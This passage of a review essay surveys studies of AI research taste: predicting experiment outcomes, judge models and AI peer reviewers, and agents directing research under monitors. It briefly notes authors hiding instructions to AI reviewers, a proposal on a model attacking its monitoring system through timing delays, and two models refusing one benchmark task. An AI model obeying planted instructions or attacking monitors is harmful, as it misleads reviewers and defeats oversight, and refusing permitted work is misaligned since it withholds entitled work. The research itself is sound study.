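Experimental results in natural science have been harder to predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments with 14% to 26% accuracy, while human experts got about 20%. The experts were better than the models at judging which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were.

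### Which of two AI research ideas works better

Choosing between two research ideas is closer to what a researcher does than spotting a false abstract. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training. Both ideas in a pair were tested in the same paper on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the one that did better on most of them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict the winner. The system could also search papers from before June 2024 for related findings before answering.

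Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a particular benchmark. They trained it on 10,619 pairs from public leaderboards. As in Tong and colleagues' test, a model had to pick the correct idea in both presentation orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, but a model that consistently chose by an irrelevant feature would score about 50%.

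| Pairs tested | Number | General model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: at least one idea newer than the model | 1,585 | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0% |
| Mule and colleagues: language-processing leaderboards | 869 | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |
| Mule and colleagues: newer results from other fields | 705 | 46.0% (GPT-5) | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues compared their system with 25 language-processing researchers on 45 difficult pairs. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raises the researchers' score to 27 pairs.

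In both studies, models did worse on the main test when they explained an answer before giving it. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% after fine-tuning on its own written reasoning, perhaps because that reasoning was poor to begin with. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to the right answer, and reached 71.35% on the leaderboard pairs, still below the 77.1% of the model that answered directly. One version trained this way scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, which neither model had trained on, compared with 63.4% for the direct model. But its explanations became superficial, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions gave no dates.

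General models can also compare finished programs without running them. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested this on 18,438 pairs of machine learning solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better one 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always picks the more complex solution. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) sets a similar task, in which a model ranks complete training recipes using only the dataset and code.

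### How these tests can overstate foresight

A model's training data may have included the result it is asked to predict. Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing how well an ordinary compression program shortens an abstract with how well the model predicts its text. A text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, this measure hardly separated articles that were in the data from articles that weren't. It would therefore probably miss a paper that appeared only once in a model's training data.

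Testing on results newer than the model lowers the risk of leakage. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so leakage is unlikely to explain their result. Leakage is harder to rule out for Mule and colleagues' 77.1%, because their training and test ideas come from the same years, and the underlying model's training data may have covered both. Comparing old and new questions doesn't always reveal leakage. In *Proof of Time*, seven of the 11 models predicted awards better for 2025 papers than for older papers, whose awards may have been in their training data. Ye and colleagues warn that the older and newer sets may also differ in difficulty.

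Wording can reveal the answer as well. BrainBench pairs a study's original abstract with an edited copy, so a model might notice the editing. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the altered sentences, accuracy fell sharply, so the models had been using the rest of the abstract. But scientists write the background after they know the result, often in a way that leads up to it. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners, and a high score need not mean that they reason about neuroscience as a scientist would.

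Wen and colleagues removed results from their descriptions and looked for other hints about which idea had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't mislead their system, and the system did about as well when the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as always choosing the idea with more advanced mathematics. On average, the system scored 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. The system seems to rely somewhat on such cues, especially whether an idea is complex or specialised, but they don't account for most of its accuracy.

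Published papers also leave out many failures. Researchers seldom publish a method that loses, so a paper's own method usually beats the methods it is compared with. A laboratory's untested ideas fail much more often. Wen and colleagues therefore tried their system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which took researchers an average of 103 hours per idea to carry out. The system predicted 21 of them correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

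Finally, a test can leave out close calls. Mule and colleagues kept leaderboard pairs only if the scores were roughly one, two or three standard deviations apart. Their fine-tuned model got 70.9% of the closest group right and about 85% of the rest. If scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of randomly chosen pairs would be closer than any they kept. Accuracy fell to 45.7% on the newer pairs from other fields, perhaps partly because those pairs were not filtered this way and partly because the field and date had changed.

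### Saving compute by skipping experiments

Even modest accuracy can be useful if the predictor's confidence indicates which predictions are right. Jaffe and Sherburn, whose *TasteVal* includes a test of predicting experiments' scores, note that a researcher who can already predict a result doesn't need to spend compute on it.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, and testing each takes 10 processor-hours. A predictor gives 60 of them a 2% chance of working, 30 a 20% chance and 10 a 60% chance. If these figures are right, testing everything takes 1,000 hours and finds an average of 13.2 ideas that work, or one every 76 hours. Skipping the 60 unlikely ideas takes 400 hours and finds an average of 12, or one every 33 hours, which is a compute multiplier of about 2.3.

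Now suppose the predictor's confidence is uninformative, as with the models in *SciPredict*, and every idea really has the same 13.2% chance of working. The laboratory still saves 600 hours, but it finds only 5.3 working ideas, or one every 76 hours, which is the same rate as testing every idea.

*MLE-World* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 machine learning programs to predict whether a program would crash, why, and what score it would get. The model caught every syntax error, which is easy to predict because the mistake is visible in the code. A developer can run only the programs for which the model's prediction is uncertain, and choose how much quality to risk to save compute. The test programs were new but came from the same tasks as the training programs, so the results show how much compute a laboratory might save on familiar tasks.

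Forecasts can also draw on small pilot experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), one agent decides which experiment would best distinguish between the candidate solutions, or whether to stop. A second agent runs the experiment, and a third predicts which solution will score best on the hidden test data. For training runs already under way, Zhao and colleagues advise using forecasts mainly where the early part of the curve doesn't make the outcome clear. They also found that forecasts lose most of their skill if a laboratory records its runs only at long intervals.

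### Surprising results

Prediction would be most useful for results that nobody expects, but these are also the hardest to test. BrainBench's method cannot predict some of them correctly, because it always picks the abstract that is less surprising to the model, even when that abstract contains the false result.

But a model may correctly predict a result that surprises people. Luo and colleagues found that the abstracts people got wrong were mostly not the ones that were hard for models (average correlation 0.15). On Wen and colleagues' 45 pairs, the system must have been right on at least seven that the experts' vote got wrong. The experts were often misled when the more mathematical idea failed, but the system was not. So a model could already help researchers spot weak ideas that look good and promising ideas that look dull.

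Asking several models gives only limited protection against a wrong forecast. The difficulty of BrainBench items for one model correlated at 0.75 with their difficulty for another, so a result that one model fails to predict will probably be missed by the others. Shared errors could steer researchers away from productive work. On the unit distance problem, for example, a predictor trained on mathematicians' expectations would have rated the search for a counterexample as a poor choice.

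In the example of 100 ideas, about 1.2 of the 60 that the laboratory skipped would have been unexpected successes. If the laboratory has plenty of other ideas as promising as the 40 it tested, going back to the 60 makes sense only if an unexpected success is worth more than 15 times as much as an expected one. This might be true when the value of research is heavy-tailed.

The laboratory could instead test five of the rejected ideas, chosen at random, in each round of 100. This adds 50 hours to the 400. After ten rounds it would have tested 50 rejected ideas, and should have seen about one success if the 2% forecasts were right, or six or seven if the predictor's confidence were unrelated to success.

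## Language models as reviewers and judges of research

A laboratory can check a forecast of an experiment's result by running the experiment. Checking whether a research proposal deserves four months of work is much harder, because somebody would have to do the work and then decide what it was worth. Developers therefore ask language models to judge proposals and papers, then compare the models' judgments with those of experienced researchers.

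### How a judge model works

The developer gives the judge model a rubric, a written list of what to look for, and asks it to score one item or pick the better of two. The developer usually shows each pair in both orders and may average the two answers. Suppose a judge gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 44% chance when A comes second. The average is 57%, a weak verdict for A. Tong and colleagues used a stricter rule that requires the same answer both times, which would make this pair a draw. To rank many items, developers can turn the comparisons into ratings, as chess federations do for players.

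A judge may also grade the same item differently when it sees it again. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open scientific problems, the judge checks each submission four times against many small requirements. A submission must meet all of them to pass, and the majority result decides. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, even though Opus was slightly more consistent on the individual requirements. This is possible because one changed answer can change the overall grade. If a judge repeats each of ten answers 95% of the time, it repeats all ten only about 60% of the time. Astra's strictness also partly explains its consistency, since a judge that fails every submission gives the same grade each time, and Astra let no submission past the first two groups of requirements.

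Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure. If two researchers agree on 77% of pairs, are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is right about 87% of the time. A judge that was always right would therefore agree with either of them on only about 87% of pairs, and a judge that shared their mistakes could score higher.

### TASTE

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that safety researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to those proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. Several rounds of selection left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal is to test whether an AI model running inside a monitoring system can use what it observes there, such as delays, to attack the system.

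Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, which suggests that discussion contributed something beyond averaging, although these samples are small.

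Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They included pairs written for different questions, which gave 166 pairs, and then limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. To estimate how well people would do, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. These scores agreed with the label 77% of the time.

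The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60%, so Fable 5's result on its own is weak evidence of skill. Its improvement with more effort is more encouraging, and it also improved from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, though this test used the same pairs.

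Some of the errors occurred because models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. They often did this when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions shown.

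### What the filters remove

Four researchers each compared three pairs of proposals for each of 45 questions, making about 540 judgments between proposals written for the same question. Only 19 of these (3.5%) met the requirements for confidence and score gap. In most of the others, the scores were close or the researcher was unsure.

In 17% of the disagreements discussed, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the two had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. These are disagreements about taste itself, and a test that keeps only clear cases will contain few of them.

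The final set also contains few good proposals, since the researcher who supplied the label gave only 8 of the 50 a score of 4 or 5. TASTE therefore mostly tests whether a model can reject a weak proposal, while a laboratory with plenty of ideas has to choose between several good ones.

Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and four proposals appear ten times each. Excluding those four proposals leaves 52 pairs. On these, estimated human agreement is 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap between people and the best model shrinks from 17 points to 8. Strong confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the more confident forecasters in DellaVigna and Vivalt's study were less accurate. Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, so nobody knows which labels are wrong.

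### TastyBench

TastyBench uses citations in place of expert opinion. Its developers took 38 papers from early 2024 about algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning. They ranked the papers by citation velocity, the slope *b* of the line that best fits

citations = *a* + *b* × months since publication

over the first 15 months. A language model extracted the main idea from each abstract, and a judge model compared the ideas in pairs. The developers turned its choices into a ranking and measured the correlation with the ranking by citation velocity.

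Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly with each of three prompts. Longer summaries of the methods helped little. When Gemini was given each paper's full introduction and methods section, it reached a correlation of 0.525, which means it put about two in three pairs in the right order. However, those sections often discuss the results.

Scientific Judge did far better at predicting citations, but it was given whole abstracts, including the results, and the papers in each test pair had very different citation counts. TastyBench's papers all had at least 20 citations and covered one narrow subject. The contrast suggests that models are much better at recognising successful papers than promising ideas, but TastyBench is too small to settle this. With 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be due to chance. TastyBench also had no human baseline.

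### AI reviewers at conferences and journals

The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that wrote machine learning papers, included an early automated reviewer and used its criticism to revise the papers. Conferences began more cautiously, with a language model commenting on more than 20,000 human-written reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), the comments were meant to make reviews less vague, and only the reviewer and the conference's chairs saw them. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

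AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting by giving each of 22,977 papers a labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. The system could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper.

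Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors, but thought AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had raised a concern that a person would have struggled to find, and 49% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to respond, so the sample may not be typical.

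In 2026 a third conference, ICML, randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, and acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%. Neither policy let models judge the papers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they did. Also, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted that they had used a language model.

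*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for AI reviewers. It compares reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, most of them rated highly by the manuscripts' authors. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. When GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). Three former journal editors, who judged ten pairs each, mostly agreed.

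Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, and that editors who haven't read a paper closely can't tell how deep a review goes. King and Worthington tested for a shared style by rewriting the human reviews to sound like the AI's, and still concluded that the AI reviews were better. But Li points to another study in which authors, who know their own papers well, preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. A judge that values thoroughness will favour AI reviews, even though an author who has to answer 30 comments may prefer to receive only the three that matter.

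### What sways a judge

The order of the items can greatly affect a model's judgment. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed one model's stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders.

Many AI reviewers have been too generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a GPT model's scores for ICLR papers correlated with the average human score at 0.62 but were too high. Two openly available models barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones. However, in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) found that six AI reviewers scored the same 150 papers very differently. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 8.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged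 4.0.

A new version of a model can judge papers much more harshly than the previous one. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested twenty models on papers that ICLR had not yet decided on. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of about two dozen papers as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 12%. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that the model rated as worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. The two models still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers, so an update changes which papers pass a fixed mark more than it changes their ranking.

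Part of the fall came from longer reviews. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, while Opus 4.6 listed 12. Guo removed the scores from both sets of reviews and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the papers from the criticisms alone. Its acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower when it read Opus 5.5's criticisms, so a more thorough reviewer can make the same paper look worse. Length can influence people too. At ICML, committee members rated reviews written under the more permissive policy slightly higher, partly because those reviews were longer.

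Polished writing can raise a paper's score without any change to the science. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording the abstract raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points out of 10. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar. Models also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves, perhaps because it is familiar. TASTE partly avoids this bias because the same model wrote every proposal.

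Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which can raise a paper's rating. ICML's organisers also hid instructions in papers, and caught several hundred reviews by people who had broken the rules by giving papers to a language model. Honestly disclosing AI use can also affect ratings. Leysen and colleagues changed only the section of a paper that describes how AI was used. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when this section said that AI had done all the work, but none changed its ratings significantly when it said that AI had helped with writing or code. An AI system that does its own research could therefore receive lower ratings for disclosing that it did the work.

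### Whether a paper is correct and whether it matters

AI reviewers are better at finding errors than at judging importance. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in published papers and had the AAAI system review the papers. It caught 76% of the flaws in correctness, such as a mistake in a derivation, but only 45% of those concerning the work's significance. In the AAAI survey, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty and importance badly.

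Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and from three AI models. The best human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were rated more significant, averaging 1.61 out of 2, compared with 1.39 for the best human's. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably led them to leave out minor ones. Identifying a paper's most important faults is also a different skill from judging whether the paper is important.

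Adding AI reviewers would not necessarily bring more points of view, because two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

Guo tested models on award-winning papers, excluding those a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rated papers on the reject side in 34 of 40 reviews and typically ranked them almost the same as ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon did better, placing the award papers at a median of 77 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 58 for ordinary submissions. Awards are an uncertain standard, though, because the two NeurIPS committees rarely chose the same papers to highlight.

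On ordinary submissions, AI reviewers may already predict human reviewers' opinions better than another human reviewer does. Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human's score. With 99 papers, the difference could be due to chance, and a model that predicts reviewers' opinions may not be able to recognise important work.

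In TASTE, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' answers on importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices, at 0.56 to 0.83, but only weakly with the researchers' choices, at 0.07 to 0.23. Their answers on novelty correlated better with the researchers' choices, at 0.36 to 0.51, but had almost no positive correlation with the models' own choices. These results suggest that the models could often identify the more novel proposal but gave novelty less weight than researchers did. Training might correct this weighting more easily than it could teach models to judge importance.

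## How well AI agents choose when they direct their own research

An agent directing its own research has to think of the experiments, decide their order and interpret each result, whereas a judge model compares proposals that somebody else wrote. The agent's performance can be easier to measure than a judge's, because a program can often score the agent's final output. The best model now does better than human experts on the main test of experimental taste, while on TASTE the best model agreed with researchers on only 60% of pairs.

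### Separating decisions from coding

That test, TasteVal, has eight AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in models' training data. The nine-language task described earlier has the same format but isn't one of the eight.

The system under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run but can't write or run experiment code. It sends a description of each experiment to the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Coder runs the experiment and reports the results, but isn't told whether a person or a model is in charge. One monitor, also a language model, rejects any description that would leave research decisions to the Coder. A second monitor sends back any report in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to do next.

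The Researcher is limited to 40 hours on one processor, as in the nine-language task. It sees its submissions' scores on a validation set, but the final score comes from a hidden test set.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder and no AI help with their decisions. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. The 20 models made six attempts per task, and each model's result is its average, which is compared with the best of a few experts' attempts rather than a typical one.

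### How the compute multiplier works

The two attempts in a comparison rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach that score / hours the model needed to reach it

The weaker attempt counts as having used all 40 hours. If the model takes 20 hours to pass the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert took 10 hours to reach the model's final score, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. A geometric mean combines the multipliers across attempts and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average out to 1.

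This method breaks down for models far from the experts' level, because any model that finishes below the expert's first result would get the same multiplier, however bad it was. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multipliers relative to the experts. A model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, which is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, gets 2.6. The figures for the newest models depend partly on this conversion.

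The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals. A final score of 0 corresponds to a deliberately naive solution, and 1 to the best expert's result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
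| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, though leaving it out for every model hardly changes their results. Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1.

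Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such acceleration.

Both trends can be right if scores rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose the expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.95 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 1 has a multiplier of 1, so a gain of about 5% in the final score doubles the multiplier. The multiplier is the right measure for a laboratory that wants known kinds of results sooner. The final score is more informative if the laboratory wants results its own experts couldn't get, and by that measure the best models are ahead by 9% to 14%.

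### How the experts and the models worked

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, compared with about 24 for Opus 5.5. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments per attempt. Fable 5.1 combined several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway unless the code was faulty.

The models were also worse at judging whether a gain was real or due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a researcher tries 20 changes that make no difference. The best of the 20 will typically score about 0.019 above average by chance, which looks like progress. Adopting a useless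 change may do little harm in a 40-hour contest, but a long research programme that builds on such changes could waste far more effort.

Jaffe and Sherburn separately tested how well models predict results. They took 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, showed models the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, and asked for the next score. They divided each error by the typical change between scores earlier in that attempt, so a forecast that missed by 0.02 when scores had typically changed by 0.04 has an error of 0.5. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608. No forecaster could get below about 0.211, because identical runs produce different scores. Models have closed half of the gap between those two figures, and on the present trend would close 90% of it by October 2030.

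Forecasting has improved slowly and steadily, with no obvious jump to match the one in the compute multiplier. Better forecasting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason recent models need less compute.

Longer thinking did help, raising Opus 5.0's multiplier from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at the maximum. In another version, Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no gain. Thinking time made little difference in Pan and colleagues' test of single decisions. It may help more in TasteVal because a Researcher can use the time to read papers and review its own results.

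### Whether TasteVal measures more than optimisation

One objection to TasteVal is that it tests how well a model can raise a score when someone else has chosen both the problem and the score. The Researcher can also check its progress after every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this objection and attribute the models' progress so far to shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods.

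Claude Fable 5.0 sorted 540 final submissions by originality. A submission counted as tuned if it followed an existing recipe, composed if it combined published components, modified if it changed the structure of at least one component, and invented if at least one component was new to the literature. None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts. None of the experts' submissions was invented either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. The tasks may not reward invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it.

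Another experiment hid the score in new versions of four tasks. The Researcher knew that the score existed but not how the Coder would calculate it, and could not see the validation set. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the new multipliers understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions.

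Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results were often a poor guide to the hidden score. Working out how to measure progress is part of a researcher's job, and the newer model seems to have been better at it, although both lost about the same proportion of their efficiency.

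Jaffe and Sherburn list other reasons for caution. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, while results from large training runs are slower and less certain. One processor is also far less computing power than a leading laboratory uses. The recent trend may slow if further progress requires new ideas.

Other features may make the models look worse than they are. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary, so a laboratory could give a model much more thinking time for the same money. Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to find the best setup for each model. But the split between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have held models back, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder.

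### Choosing the next step in a real investigation

Anthropic tested similar decisions in its own researchers' work, where no score was available. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

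Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The 13-point rise, measured over 129 moments, is slightly more than chance would easily produce.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than they do. As a check on the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't simply favour suggestions from other Claude models. A low figure was partly to be expected, though, since it is hard to improve on a move that was already good.

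If a researcher always followed the model and these two rates held for every decision, wrong turns would have to make up about two thirds of all decisions for the model's suggestions to be better half the time. A researcher would do better to ask for a second opinion only when a wrong turn seems likely, but recognising when that is the case also takes judgment.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's path ended but had to imagine how the model's would have gone. This is the gap in research records described earlier. The test also provides little evidence about problem selection, because the researcher had already decided what to investigate.

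### Good designs for less valuable questions

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested problem selection and study design together. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser, and then wrote 15 proposals. More than 260 of the proposals were usable.

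Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about an important question, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

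GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though such states usually differ in many other ways. Models released from January 2026 onwards looked for natural experiments, in which some event divides people or places almost at random. One example is an election so close that chance could have decided the winner. Almost all of these newer models produced designs that beat Snyder's more than half the time. The change came within weeks of the one in TasteVal, which covers a very different field.

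The questions improved much less. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 93% win rate for its designs, but no OpenAI model reached 50% for its questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder on questions.

Snyder's questions set a high standard, because Hall and Myers chose highly cited papers by one of the field's best researchers. His designs were somewhat easier to beat. Many of the papers are decades old, and he had to use data that existed, while nobody has checked whether the models' proposed studies would work.

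A more serious problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a question important, or that there may be no common standard to learn. They add that people may value a question partly because a person chose it, although the graders did not know who had written each proposal. If graders' opinions were entirely random, every model would win about half the time. Win rates well below that suggest some shared preference, perhaps mainly among the AI graders.

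### Comparing ideas with later research

An alternative to asking graders is to check whether researchers later did something similar to what a model proposed. This approach grew out of doubts about expert ratings. In a 2024 study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, described in *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), Chenglei Si and colleagues found that a language model's ideas seemed more novel than experts' ideas but less feasible. *IdeaTaste* reports that the models' early advantage narrowed once researchers carried out the ideas. Proposals can look better on paper than they turn out to be, which is a reason to be careful with the high marks for design in Hall and Myers' test.

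Jiang had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, write 200 ideas about ten AI topics. For half of them, the model could search papers from before June 2023. For the other half, it knew only the name of the topic. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 that appeared over the next 30 months, and scored each of those papers:

0.6 × citations, scaled from 0 to 1 + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a leading conference

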